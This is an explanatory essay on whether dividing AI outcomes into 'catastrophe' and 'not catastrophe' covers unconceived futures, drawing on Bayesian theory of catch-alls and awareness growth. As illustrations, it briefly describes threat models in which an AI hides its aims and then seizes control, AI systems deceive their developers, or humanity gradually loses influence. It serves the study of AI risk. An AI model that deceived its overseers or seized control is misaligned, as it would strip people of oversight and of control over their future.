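# "Catastrophe or Not": Whether Two-Way Partitions of AI Outcomes Cover What Nobody Has Conceived

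## What it means to divide AI outcomes into "catastrophe" and "not catastrophe"

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence often express their worry as a single number, informally called P(doom), which is the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, describes P(doom) as a subjective probability that researchers, policymakers and industry leaders now use seriously, and says that "doom" usually covers human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation. Estimates vary widely. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the likelihood of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a group of worried participants at 0.25.

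Although the two groups were far apart, both answered a question of the same form, which is how likely the actual future is to satisfy the predicate "is a future in which AI causes a catastrophe". A two-way partition divides possible outcomes into those that satisfy a predicate and those that do not. It is attractive because it seems to cover every outcome, even those nobody has thought of yet. Whether it does is disputed, and following the dispute requires a few ideas from probability theory.

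### Propositions, credences and partitions

A proposition is a claim that is true or false in each of the possibilities under consideration. "AI causes a catastrophe" is a proposition once someone has defined "catastrophe". We can therefore treat a proposition as the set of possibilities in which it is true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* does. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. A thinker's possibility space is the set of possibilities over which she spreads her credences.

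Propositions form a partition when they are mutually exclusive (no two can be true together) and jointly exhaustive (at least one must be true). For example, "Monday" through "Sunday" partition the days of the week, and so do "Tuesday" and "some day other than Tuesday".

Most Bayesians, the philosophers and statisticians who describe rational belief in terms of credences, hold that credences should obey the rules of probability. Under these rules, no credence is negative, the credences in all the separate possibilities add up to one, and the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities it contains. They also assume that the propositions form an algebra, so anyone who has a credence in C also has one in not-C. Therefore, P(C) + P(not-C) = 1.

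The usual argument for these rules uses a pair of bets that guarantees a loss. In the encyclopedia's example, someone has a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, and pays for bets in proportion to her credence. She pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $105 to get $100 back and loses $5. The argument does not require her to be able to picture how the proposition might come true.

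This depends on her having the credences in the first place. Some Bayesians, including Bruno de Finetti, take the rules to require only that whatever credences a person has can be extended to a full set that obeys the rules. On that reading, a person can lack a credence in catastrophe and still be coherent. If she does have one, the remainder goes to "not catastrophe".

### From scenarios to an overall probability

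Few people arrive at a credence in something as large as an AI catastrophe by staring at the word. They think through scenarios, meaning more specific ways in which a catastrophe could happen or fail to happen. The law of total probability combines what they think about the scenarios into an overall probability, the credence in catastrophe by any route at all:

P(C) = Σ P(C | s) × P(s), adding up over all the scenarios s

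P(s) is the credence that scenario s happens, and P(C | s) is the credence in catastrophe given that it does. The result is an average of the P(C | s) values, weighted by P(s). If a scenario settles whether catastrophe occurs, P(C | s) is 1 or 0.

*Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson's book about reasoning with unknown possibilities, has an example that illustrates the law of total probability. A conservationist is thinking of releasing a moth to eat an invasive cactus, and her credence that the moth will eat it is 0.9. She might reach that figure by thinking about the weather. Using invented weather figures, suppose she gives a drought a credence of 0.2, and thinks the moth would eat the cactus with probability 0.7 in a drought and 0.95 otherwise. Then her overall credence is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.14 + 0.76 = 0.9.

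The law holds only if the scenarios form a partition. "Drought" and "no drought" always do. A hand-made list of AI scenarios may not, and the resulting error depends on how the forecaster handled the missing scenarios. If she reserved some credence for them, the sum is the probability of a catastrophe *by a listed route*, which is only a lower bound on P(C). If she spread all her credence over the list, so that the weights add up to one, the sum is the probability of catastrophe assuming the list is complete. That figure can be too high or too low, depending on how dangerous the missing scenarios are compared with the listed ones.

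### Listing possibilities and negating a predicate

One can try to cover every possible outcome by listing scenarios and hoping the list is complete, or by choosing a property and dividing outcomes into those that have it and those that don't. It's easy to do the first while believing one has done the second.

Another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples shows how. A tenant deciding whether to keep renting a flat or buy one considers two possibilities: the rented flat will be available at a higher rent, or it will be available at the same or a lower rent. This pair omits a possibility that occurs to the tenant only later, which is that the landlord might sell, leaving no flat to rent. The pair looks exhaustive because a rent either goes up or doesn't, but it lists only cases in which the flat can still be rented. If the second possibility had been "it is *not* the case that the flat will be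 available at a higher rent", it would have included a sale even if nobody had thought of one.

Statisticians were arguing about incomplete lists of hypotheses long before anyone used the phrase P(doom). In an exchange published in 1962 and reposted on a statistics blog as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), G. A. Barnard denied that anyone can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data, and pointed out that probabilities add up to one only if every possibility is included. Leonard Savage agreed that lists tend to be less complete than they look. Someone who asks for the melting point of californium, he remarked, has assumed that it melts, when it might turn straight into vapour or behave like glass. But he said that one can always complete the list by adding "something else".

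That last item is a catch-all, the proposition "something other than the possibilities I have listed". It completes the list, but probabilities conditional on it are hard to specify. Barnard asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and answered that we do not know. Savage himself expected such probabilities to be "particularly vague".

The negation of a predicate like "catastrophe" is different from a catch-all for futures nobody has described, though the two are easy to confuse. "Not a catastrophe" includes many futures that people have described in detail, such as one in which AI progress stalls, or one in which AI cures diseases and otherwise leaves life much as it was. And a future nobody has described could turn out to be a catastrophe or not.

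### A forecaster hears of a new route to catastrophe

Imagine a forecaster who has only ever thought about AI catastrophe as a sudden takeover. In her picture an AI system becomes far more capable than the people around it, perhaps hides its aims for a while, and then seizes control. This would not be an eccentric gap in her thinking. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that the usual discussion concentrates on abrupt events of this kind and neglects slower routes. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes an existential catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". Before the forecaster learns of anything else, her possibilities sort like this:

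| | Catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios she has thought of | Sudden AI takeover | People stay in control |
| Scenarios she has not thought of | A slow loss of human influence, and perhaps others | Futures that avoid catastrophe in ways she has never imagined |

The columns are the two-way partition. The top row is her list, and the bottom row is what a catch-all would have to cover.

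*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without any AI turning against people. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests reasonably well partly because they needed people to do the work. As AI takes over the work, that need disappears. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose out to firms that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care whether its citizens are represented. Economic power brings political power, which in turn protects economic power, and eventually people can no longer command resources or influence what happens to them. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could be permanent, and they count it as an existential catastrophe.

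The forecaster has undergone awareness growth, which means she has come to entertain a possibility that she did not entertain before. For Steele and Stefánsson, a person is aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into her decision as things stand, without more evidence or reflection. People who lived before anyone had the concept of an electron were unaware of electrons in this sense, but a person can also have the right concepts and be unaware of a possibility because she is thinking about something else. Our forecaster was unaware of the slow loss even though she might well have understood it in a minute if anyone had mentioned it.

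The kind of growth she has undergone depends on how she had divided the future. Suppose her two possibilities were "AI seizes control suddenly" and "people keep control". The slow loss is incompatible with both, so she has to add it as a new possibility, which is an expansion of her possibility space. Suppose instead that they were "AI seizes control suddenly" and "AI does not seize control suddenly". The second possibility already included the slow loss, along with all the futures that go well, so she only has to separate it from them, which is a refinement. If she had divided the future into "humanity permanently loses control" and "humanity does not", hearing of the slow loss would again be a refinement, this time of the bad side.

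Steele and Stefánsson notice the same ambiguity in the conservationist's case. When she realises that the moth might itself become a pest, she refines her possibilities if she had left the matter open, and expands them if she had implicitly assumed that the moth would be harmless. An observer can't always tell which of these happened. Similarly, a forecaster who writes "no takeover" may mean only that no takeover happens, or she may be picturing a comfortable world with people in charge.

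Refinement can also continue for as long as people keep having ideas. In Kasirzadeh's slow route to catastrophe, smaller AI-driven disruptions accumulate and weaken institutions until a modest shock causes a collapse from which civilisation does not recover. This differs from the route in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) groups both under a new class of gradual scenarios, which it contrasts with older accounts of sudden takeover. A forecaster who had just added "slow loss of human influence" to her list might now want to divide that category further.

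If her list had included the catch-all "something else" from the beginning, she would never have needed an expansion. She would have split "something else" into the slow loss and a smaller "something else". In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends treating all awareness growth as refinement in this way, while Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a thinker can make sense of a catch-all wide enough to cover every such case.

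### Why anyone needs the two-way partition

These distinctions matter outside philosophy mainly because many people doubt that AI outcomes have usable probabilities. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts forecasting as an academic activity but objects to governments acting on the results. Lohn goes further and argues that probability is the wrong tool for the question, because our uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance and only slightly from chance. He compares the situation to a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. The die could have anywhere from one to four starred faces, although you might put the chance of a star at 1/3 based on the faces you have seen. Lohn would have experts report three numbers that add up to one: their certainty of catastrophe, their certainty of no catastrophe, and their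 ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

Every AI outcome either is a catastrophe or isn't, so a probability distribution over those two categories covers every outcome, including those nobody has conceived. This is the shortest reply to the extreme claim that no distribution can cover AI outcomes because the future may hold things for which nobody has a category. Lohn's die does not contradict this reply. "Ignorance" in his scheme is the amount of missing evidence, not another possible result of a roll. Each hidden face either has a star or doesn't, so "star" and "no star" cover the whole die, including the half that nobody has seen.

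Some critics of the reply say that a person can negate a predicate only within the space of possibilities she grasps. This worry is close to the "state-space uncertainty" that, according to Grossi (2025) in *What are the odds?*, affects any estimate of P(doom). Others accept that the partition is complete but object that the probability assigned to catastrophe is unstable because, as *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* argues, the evidence so far fits rival pictures of the future about equally well. Still others object that the meanings of the words shift, so a forecaster who stretches "catastrophe" to include the slow loss of human influence may be answering a different question from the one she began with.

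## The case that a predicate and its negation leave nothing out

The first part of the defence of the two-way partition rests on how Bayesians set up credences and takes only a few lines to prove. The rest is harder because it concerns possibilities nobody has thought of, and many philosophers deny that a rational person can have a usable credence in those.

### Closure under negation

If two propositions belong to the algebra of propositions to which a person assigns credences, so do their negations, "both are true" and "at least one is true". Mathematicians call such a set a Boolean algebra, and the philosopher Chloé de Canson uses the term "Boolean norm" for the requirement that a rational person's propositions form one.

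Let C be "AI causes a catastrophe". The smallest algebra that contains C has four members: C, not-C, "C or not-C", and "C and not-C". In *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, a master's thesis on awareness growth, Romanovskiy (2022) infers from the basic rules of probability that P(C) + P(not-C) = 1, because "C or not-C" must be true and "C and not-C" can't be.

This derivation uses no scenarios. Someone who had never imagined how AI might cause a catastrophe, or how people might avoid one, could still have a credence of 0.1 in C, which would commit her to a credence of 0.9 in not-C.

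Scenarios come in once she names one. Let T be "AI seizes control suddenly", and suppose that a takeover would count as a catastrophe. Because the algebra is closed, it now has to contain "C and not-T", which means a catastrophe by some route other than a takeover. She may have no such route in mind, but she has a credence in the proposition all the same:

P(C) = P(T) + P(C and not-T)

"C and not-T" is a catch-all for the bad futures. A defender of the two-way partition can therefore avoid the argument about catch-alls only until someone mentions a scenario. After that, she needs catch-alls to be legitimate, as de Canson argues they are in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*.

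### The wrapped book

De Canson defends what she calls orthodox Bayesianism. An orthodox Bayesian holds that credences should obey the rules of probability, and that a person who learns some evidence should adopt the credences she previously had conditional on that evidence, which is called conditionalisation. The orthodox Bayesian also takes the possibility space to cover everything that could be the case, whether or not the thinker has thought of it. What could be the case doesn't change when somebody has a new idea, so the space can't grow, and any growth in awareness has to happen inside it.

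De Canson's running example is a person holding a gift-wrapped book who wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems, and who has never heard of short stories. She describes three ways the person's awareness might grow. The last column below adds an equivalent of each for a forecaster who has thought only of "sudden takeover" and "people stay in control".

| Kind of growth | What the recipient realises | Possibilities afterwards | Counterpart for the forecaster |
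|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | The book could be a hardback or a paperback | Hardback novel, paperback novel, hardback poems, paperback poems | Either outcome could come before or after 2050 |
| Internal | Poems can be in verse or in prose | Novel, verse poems, prose poems | One AI system could take over, or many could |
| Lateral | The book could be a collection of short stories | Novel, poems, short stories | People could lose their influence slowly |

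Nearly everyone in this debate treats orthogonal and internal growth as refinement. When the recipient learns about prose poems, she divides her existing credence in "poems" between two sorts of poem. Lateral growth looks different, because a book of short stories is neither a novel nor a collection of poems. If she had already divided all her credence between those two, she has to give short stories zero.

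Conditionalisation can never raise a credence of zero. It sets the new credence in a hypothesis H, after evidence E, to P(H and E) / P(E), and if P(H) is zero then P(H and E) is zero too. Romanovskiy's example is general relativity. Nineteenth-century physicists had not thought of it, and if they had divided all their credence among the theories they knew, then under this rule no observation could have persuaded them of it.

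The orthodox Bayesian avoids the trap by including "other" from the start, meaning a book that is neither a novel nor a collection of poems. The critics agree that this would work, but they object that nobody can say how much credence "other" should get.

### The charge that catch-alls are defective

De Canson finds versions of this complaint in many authors and reconstructs it as an argument with three premises:

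1. Catch-all propositions are unintelligible, in that the thinker can't specify what they say.
2. Unintelligible propositions are intractable, in that there is no principled way to give them a probability.
3. We must reject any project that involves intractable propositions.

It follows that we must reject any project that needs catch-alls, orthodox Bayesianism included.

The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, one of the people she has in mind, wrote that a catch-all is a hypothesis "only in a Pickwickian sense", which is to say in name only. Richard Bradley asks on what basis we could settle the probability of something about which we know nothing. Several authors illustrate the point with physicists at the end of the nineteenth century. The physicists could compare two classical theories by checking how well each fitted their measurements. They could not check how well "some theory that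 nobody has formulated" fitted them, because it made no predictions to compare. (This difficulty about likelihoods survives in a more careful form, and a later section takes it up.)

The argument works against catch-alls in particular only if they are difficult to judge in a way that other propositions are not. Defenders of the argument accept this. They say the physicists had no special trouble judging one known theory against the other, and ran into trouble only when they asked how likely it was that both were wrong.

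The same contrast seems to apply to AI. A forecaster judging how likely a takeover is can look at whether AI systems deceive their developers, or at how much access companies give them. It is much less obvious what she should look at to judge the likelihood of "a catastrophe by some route I haven't thought of".

### What one can know about a possibility one can't describe

In her main reply, De Canson disputes the step from "unintelligible" to "intractable". Suppose the recipient knows that her friend loves experimental literature. She then has good reason to think the book is probably something other than a novel or a collection of poems, since those would be too ordinary for this friend. She can't say what else it would be, and her ignorance is part of her evidence, because such a friend is likely to choose something the recipient has never heard of.

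The physicists can reason in a similar way. Henri Poincaré described the history of science as a series of theories that scientists adopted and soon abandoned. A physicist who takes that record seriously has grounds for thinking that nobody has formulated the correct theory yet. In both cases the thinker knows something about the catch-all that bears on its probability, even though she can't say what it contains.

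Statisticians even have formulas for a version of this reasoning, which come partly from the problem of estimating how likely the next specimen is to belong to a species that nobody has recorded. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, works out how a person would have to choose between bets for such formulas to describe her beliefs, and mentions research on existential risk as a field that needs well-justified rules for predicting novelty. The person in his model can have no beliefs about particular objects she has never conceived of. She can still have beliefs about whether the next object will be a new one. One rule, which he takes from work by Jim Pitman and Sandy Zabell, is

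P(next one is new) = (α × k + θ) / (n + θ)

Here n is the number of objects she has met so far, and k is the number that were new to her when they appeared. The number θ reflects how much novelty she expected at the start, and α reflects how strongly past novelty leads her to expect more.

Suppose a forecaster has read nine papers, each about one route to an AI catastrophe, and four of the routes were new to her when she read about them. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the probability that the tenth paper describes a new route is (0.5 × 4 + 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.3. Setting α = 0 and θ = 1 gives a rule that Augustus De Morgan published in 1838, and the probability is then 1/10.

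The gap between 0.3 and 0.1 shows how much the answer depends on α. The rule also assumes that the papers reach her by much the same process each time, so that the order of new and familiar routes doesn't matter. The formula gives the probability that a paper contains a new idea, but it doesn't give the probability that the idea comes true, or how likely an unlisted catastrophe is. It is still a counterexample to the claim that nothing can be said about the probability of what one can't describe.

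Romanovskiy agrees with de Canson that the history of science supports a high credence in the catch-all when the question is what matter is fundamentally made of. He doubts that this carries over to a question like the origin of syphilis, where the candidates are that it was native to Europe, that it came from the Americas, or that it evolved from an ancestor that came from the Americas. The failure of old physical theories is little evidence about whether a fourth answer is correct, and a person might reasonably reply "I have no idea" and refuse to bet.

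He may be right about syphilis, but the argument still fails. It says that unintelligible propositions are intractable as such, so a few tractable ones are enough to refute it. His example does show that each catch-all needs its own evidence. For AI catastrophe, there is some evidence that the present list of routes is incomplete, because researchers have kept describing new ones, such as the slow loss of human influence in *Gradual Disempowerment*. This is much weaker evidence of how likely the missing routes are to happen.

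### Why "no rain" is in the same position

De Canson also doubts that anyone can say what makes a catch-all unintelligible. She tries three definitions. If a proposition is intelligible only to someone who can list all its instances, then "the book is a novel" fails, since nobody can list every novel. If it is enough to recognise an instance when one sees it, then "neither a novel nor a collection of poems" passes, because the recipient would know such a book if she unwrapped it. If the recipient has to give an example, it passes again, because she can point to the nearest book that is neither. Anyone who objects that pointing doesn't count must explain why naming *Mrs Dalloway* does count as an example of a novel, and that explanation would be the missing account of intelligibility.

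Some propositions that are clearly not catch-alls are just as opaque as catch-alls. Suppose a physicist tells de Canson that the candidates for a fundamental theory are super-symmetry and quantum gravity, and that there may be others. She has no training in physics, so she understands "super-symmetry" no better than "some other theory". Many readers of AI forecasts are in a similar position with terms like "deceptive alignment", and it would be odd to say that they therefore shouldn't assign credences to claims that use those terms.

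Catch-alls also aren't always the hardest propositions to assign a probability to. The recipient whose friend talks constantly about experimental writing may find "neither a novel nor poems" easier to judge than "a novel". *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked AI researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide their probability among five scenarios and "other". Of the 135 researchers contacted, 75 replied. The median share for "other" was 20%, while the medians for the five named scenarios ran from 10% to 12.5%. But the researchers also disagreed widely about the named scenarios, which suggests that describing a scenario in detail isn't enough to make its probability easy to find, though it doesn't show that anyone's figure for "other" was reliable.

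Tractability comes in degrees, and most propositions that interest Bayesians are at least somewhat hard to assess. If we must reject projects involving intractable propositions, a standard strict enough to exclude every catch-all would also exclude much of what people use probability for, including estimating the probability of a sudden takeover.

Another reason orthodox Bayesians can't treat catch-alls as a special case is that, as de Canson points out, the Boolean norm already requires them. A person with credences in "novel" and "poems" must also have one in "novel or poems", and hence in its negation, which is the catch-all. This holds even if she will never have another idea, though the critics write as though people add catch-alls to a model only to leave room for ideas that might arrive later.

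The same norm requires anyone who has a credence in rain to have one in "no rain". People don't usually think of "no rain" as a catch-all, but it covers every other kind of weather, including sunshine, fog and kinds that nobody has named. We could also start from "dry" and call rain "not dry". A Boolean algebra records only how propositions imply, exclude and combine with one another, and those relations don't determine which of the pair is the real proposition and which is the leftover.

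In the case of AI, this makes it hard to accept a credence in "humanity keeps control of its future" while objecting to one in "humanity does not keep control of its future". A critic might say that we can picture only the first, but someone who has read a lot about takeovers may well be able to picture only the second.

### The cost of leaving the catch-all out

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a thinker can make sense of such a wide negation, and prefer to build the possibility space from the propositions she is aware of. De Canson's *On Algebra Relativisation* (2024) argues that this has an absurd consequence. Suppose a person choosing a film can name only two genres, comedy and thriller. If the space contains nothing else, "comedy or thriller" must be true in the model, and her credence in it must be 1. On standard decision theory, she should then be willing to bet her life on it. But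 she can be unable to name a third genre without thinking that there isn't one, and people who know little about film often suspect that a film belongs to a genre they have never heard of.

The philosopher Michael Strevens makes a similar argument about bets. Romanovskiy replies that when someone offers you a bet that loses if none of your listed possibilities is true, the offer draws your attention to that outcome, and you can refuse the bet. The argument therefore shows that you should have a catch-all, such as "none of the above", after hearing the offer, but leaves open whether you needed one before. Romanovskiy thinks people often deliberate sensibly without a catch-all, because they are working on a limited problem and have assumed for the time being that their list is adequate.

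That seems a fair description of someone deciding where to have dinner. It helps a critic of P(doom) less, because the question "How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe?" works like the offer of a bet. Anyone who understands the question is aware of both possibilities, that the predicate applies and that it doesn't, though she may still have a poor idea of which outcomes fall under each.

### Awareness growth as refinement

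If no formal feature separates catch-alls from other propositions, then lateral growth isn't a separate kind of growth either. It seemed special because the new possibility was incompatible with all the old ones, but that was true only because the catch-all wasn't counted among them. Once it is counted, the person who learns about short stories does the same thing as the person who learns about prose poems. She already had a credence in "other", and she now divides "other" into "short stories" and a smaller "other" for books that are not novels, poems or short stories.

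De Canson concludes that all awareness growth is refinement, which she describes as an increase in discernment. Before the recipient knew about short stories, every book that was neither a novel nor poetry looked alike to her, and afterwards she can tell some of them apart. On a view associated with David Lewis, a proposition is a set of possible worlds. All the worlds were therefore there from the beginning, and the recipient has learned to distinguish some of them. Her other propositions stay as they were. Even Steele and Stefánsson call this model of awareness growth "far more elegant" than their own, although they don't adopt it.

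This account doesn't fit someone who is convinced that every book must be a novel or a collection of poems. She thinks "other" is impossible, so she has no such category to divide when she learns about short stories. De Canson replies that this person is mistaken about what is necessary, and that orthodox Bayesianism has long had trouble with such mistakes because it expects people to recognise every necessary truth. The problem is real, but awareness growth didn't create it. De Canson's later paper also allows a model in which the space covers whatever the thinker takes to be possible. For this thinker, that space would have no catch-all, and betting her life on "novel or poems" would be rational given her beliefs.

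The refinement view describes what happens when someone becomes aware of a new possibility, but leaves open how much credence that possibility should get. People who agree with de Canson about the first question may disagree about the second. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, still maintains that orthodox Bayesianism has no answer to the question of how beliefs should change after someone encounters a completely new possibility.

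### Dividing up a credence of 0.10

Suppose a forecaster's credence in catastrophe is 0.10. She gives 0.06 to a sudden takeover, which leaves 0.04 for all other routes to catastrophe. She then reads about the slow loss of human influence and gives that route 0.01. It was already among the other routes, so she takes the 0.01 from their 0.04.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 0.06 | 0.06 |
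| Slow loss of influence | Not yet separate from "other routes" | 0.01 |
| Other routes | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| **Catastrophe by any route** | **0.10** | **0.10** |
| **Not a catastrophe** | **0.90** | **0.90** |

The philosopher John Earman called this kind of step "shaving off". Here it changes nothing above the level of "other routes", so the forecaster's overall probability was the same on both days.

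A second forecaster, by contrast, considers only two possibilities: a sudden takeover, at 0.06, and people staying comfortably in control, at 0.94. Neither includes a slow loss of control, so if she keeps her old credences she has to give it zero. Conditionalisation can't raise that figure, even while she watches the slow loss happen. To raise it, she has to throw away her old credences and start again.

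The first forecaster's reserve is finite. If she reads about three more routes and gives each of them 0.01, "other routes" is empty and she is where the second forecaster began. Earman objected to catch-alls on this ground, since each new idea leaves less probability for the next, until new ideas get too little to stand a chance. She can delay this by giving each new route less. She can also move credence across from "not a catastrophe". If she had given the slow loss 0.03 while leaving 0.03 for other routes, her overall probability would have risen to 0.12 and the other side would have fallen to 0.88, and those figures obey the rules equally well. The rules require the parts to add up to the whole on each day, but whether the whole should be the same on both days is a separate dispute that they don't settle.

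### What coherence secures

A forecaster who reasons in this way is coherent, so she is safe from pairs of bets that guarantee a loss. She also never has to give an outcome a probability of zero just because it is a surprise. If she has some credence in both C and not-C, whatever happens will fall under a proposition to which she gave some credence. To allow for a surprising *route* to catastrophe, she also needs some credence in "C and not-T". If her credence in catastrophe were 0.06, all of it for takeover, her two-way partition would still be valid, but she would have left no probability for any other kind of catastrophe.

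Other people can also score her forecast. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.10 scores 0.01 if there is no catastrophe and 0.81 if there is one, whether or not she had thought of the route by which it came. If she had forecast only a takeover, at 0.06, and humanity had instead lost its influence slowly, she would have scored an excellent 0.0036, even though the thing she was worried about, a catastrophe, had happened. Scoring does require people to agree on what counts as a catastrophe, and after extinction nobody would be left to do it. It works better for smaller predicates with a date attached.

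None of this means that 0.10 is a good estimate. Romanovskiy uses a coin to show how weak a requirement coherence is. Someone who gives heads a credence of 1/2 obeys the rules of probability, and so does someone who is certain of heads for no reason. He quotes Leonard Savage's remark that the theory "does not censure the neighbor whom we find superstitious or paranoid". Likewise, the sceptics and the worried participants whose estimates Lohn cites can both be coherent, but their estimates can't both be close to the probability that the evidence supports.

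If the forecaster reached 0.10 by adding 0.06 and 0.04, her total is only as good as her guess about routes she can't describe. If she began with 0.10 and found the 0.04 by subtraction, she needs a reason for the 0.10 that doesn't depend on a list of routes, perhaps a comparison with other powerful technologies. The friend's taste in books gave the recipient a reason of this kind. De Canson's argument allows a forecaster to have one too, but she has to produce it.

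## The case that a negation reaches only as far as the thinker's concepts

De Canson's defence depends on a possibility space containing everything that could be the case, whether or not the thinker has thought of it. Steele and Stefánsson think this is the wrong space for describing anyone's beliefs. They agree that a rational person is certain of "C or not-C" and that her credences in C and not-C add up to one. But they take not-C to mean the rest of *her* possibilities, which change when she has a new idea. On their view, a forecaster with a credence of 0.9 in "not a catastrophe" has spread that 0.9 over the catastrophe-free futures she recognises, and someone with more ideas would spread it over more futures.

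### Possibilities built from a thinker's own ideas

*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, a 2021 article in the journal *Mind*, presents a model that starts with the basic propositions a person has in mind, which are simple claims that don't contain "not", "and" or "or". These make up her awareness context. A possibility assigns "true" or "false" to every basic proposition, so n basic propositions give 2ⁿ assignments. She discards the assignments she regards as inconsistent, and the rest are her possibility space. To find not-A, she removes from that space the possibilities in which A is true.

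In their example, someone wonders what a cinema will show tonight. Her basic propositions are "French", "German", "thriller" and "comedy", which give 16 assignments of true and false. She assumes the film has exactly one language and one genre, so she keeps four. "Not a thriller" stands for two of these, a French comedy and a German comedy. When it occurs to her that the film might be a drama, she has six possibilities, and "not a thriller" stands for four of them.

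Steele and Stefánsson leave the basic propositions uninterpreted; that is, they don't specify which possible worlds would make each one true. They want to represent how the options look to the thinker. If we identified her certainties with the set of all possible worlds, they argue, we would credit her with grasping every possibility.

### How "not a catastrophe" changes

Suppose a forecaster has two basic propositions, C ("AI causes a catastrophe") and K ("people keep control of their future"). She keeps two of the four possible truth assignments.

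| C: catastrophe | K: people keep control | Does she count it as possible? |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | No. She thinks a catastrophe would end human control |
| True | False | Yes |
| False | True | Yes |
| False | False | No. She assumes that people stay in charge if there is no catastrophe |

She then reads about a future, H, in which people hand the running of the world to AI systems and live well. She doesn't regard it as a catastrophe, but people in it have clearly given up control. Three basic propositions allow eight truth assignments, and she keeps the three in which exactly one of C, K and H is true.

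| Her basic propositions | "Not-C" stands for | "C or not-C" stands for |
|---|---|---|
| C, K | K | C, K |
| C, K, H | K, H | C, K, H |

She was certain of "C or not-C" before and after reading about H. She might even report a credence of 0.9 in not-C both times, although she first assigned all of it to K and later divided it between K and H.

Steele and Stefánsson still regard not-C as the same proposition throughout. They do this by treating a proposition as a function from awareness contexts to sets of possibilities. Given the context {C, K}, not-C returns {K}, and given {C, K, H}, it returns {K, H}. Someone could object that the forecaster has exchanged one proposition for another with the same name. Steele and Stefánsson reply that if we want to represent her own perspective, it is more natural to take her at her word.

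C can grow too. If she had read about people destroying one another with AI weapons that they still controlled, she would have had to readmit the combination of catastrophe and human control that she had ruled out. So the model makes the reach of every proposition, negated or not, depend on what the thinker has in mind.

The model didn't force the first forecaster to rule out "no catastrophe, but people don't keep control". A more cautious forecaster could have kept that possibility without being able to say what such a future would be like. On reading about H, she would have split the possibility in two. Her not-C would have covered H all along, unlike the first forecaster's, though both might have written "not a catastrophe: 0.9".

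### Why a complement needs a whole

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a thinker could give "none of the above" a definite meaning. They therefore question the initially plausible proposal that everyone should keep a possibility for it, as the cautious forecaster did.

Their worry concerns the complement of a set, which in mathematics is everything outside it *within some larger set*. On an ordinary die, the complement of {2, 4, 6} is {1, 3, 5}, but on a twenty-sided die it has seventeen members. To make sense of "everything else", a thinker would therefore need some universal set of possibilities from which to subtract the ones she can describe. By assumption, she can't describe everything in that set, so it is hard to see how she could have access to it. There might not even be a coherent set of that kind. They credit the philosopher Alan Hájek with putting the problem this way.

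The worry about AI forecasts is that "not a catastrophe", in its widest sense, means all possible futures except the catastrophes. A forecaster who means it that way would need some understanding of "all possible futures".

They are troubled by a catch-all proposition, one meant to cover "all other ways the world might be". But they concede that its abstractness can't be the whole problem, because abstractness is a matter of degree. "Something will go wrong with the computers" is more abstract than "the server will overheat", and people have sensible credences in both. They admit that an objection to abstract propositions as such would prove too much, and they even say that wiser people routinely entertain very abstract propositions to allow for a wide range of contingencies.

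### Objective and subjective catch-alls

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two meanings of "something else". The first is an *objective* catch-all, which contains every possibility incompatible with the ones the thinker is aware of. Only someone with a wider view, such as a historian or the thinker herself at a later date, could say what belongs in it. A historian of physics can count special relativity among the "other theories" and say that physicists who had never thought of it implicitly gave it a probability of zero. Steele and Stefánsson accept that this is useful for some purposes, but it describes the physicists' beliefs from the historian's point of view.

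A *subjective* catch-all stands for whatever the thinker suspects she has left out, so she doesn't need a universal set to form one. Steele and Stefánsson use subjective catch-alls themselves when they discuss people who expect to have new ideas. They cite the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who base the probability of such a catch-all on how the person's awareness has fallen short in the past.

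Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, model this kind of suspicion with the example of a family doctor who knows that specialists are aware of treatments she has never heard of. In their model, each possible world has its own language. The doctor can think she might be in a world whose language contains terms she doesn't understand, which label things she is missing. If she also thinks she might be in a world whose language she understands completely, she is unsure whether she is missing anything.

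The "other" category in the survey of AI researchers described earlier is a subjective catch-all. Its share measures how much respondents suspected the named scenarios had left out, which could be very different from how much the scenarios actually left out.

A subjective catch-all can also be too narrow. In Steele and Stefánsson's example of the tenant, the catch-all is "other ways in which the landlord affects my living arrangement", which covers the sale of the flat but not a fire. Similarly, a forecaster who reserves some credence for "other ways in which AI systems might turn on people" has reserved none for a slow loss of influence in which no system turns on anyone.

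Steele and Stefánsson decline to build even a subjective catch-all into their general model, because they also want to ask what rationality requires of people who have no idea that they are missing anything.

### Whether the thinker needs access to the whole space

De Canson's view suggests an answer to the cogency worry. If the possibility space doesn't depend on what anyone entertains, the forecaster needs to understand "catastrophe" and "not" to divide it, but she doesn't need to survey it first.

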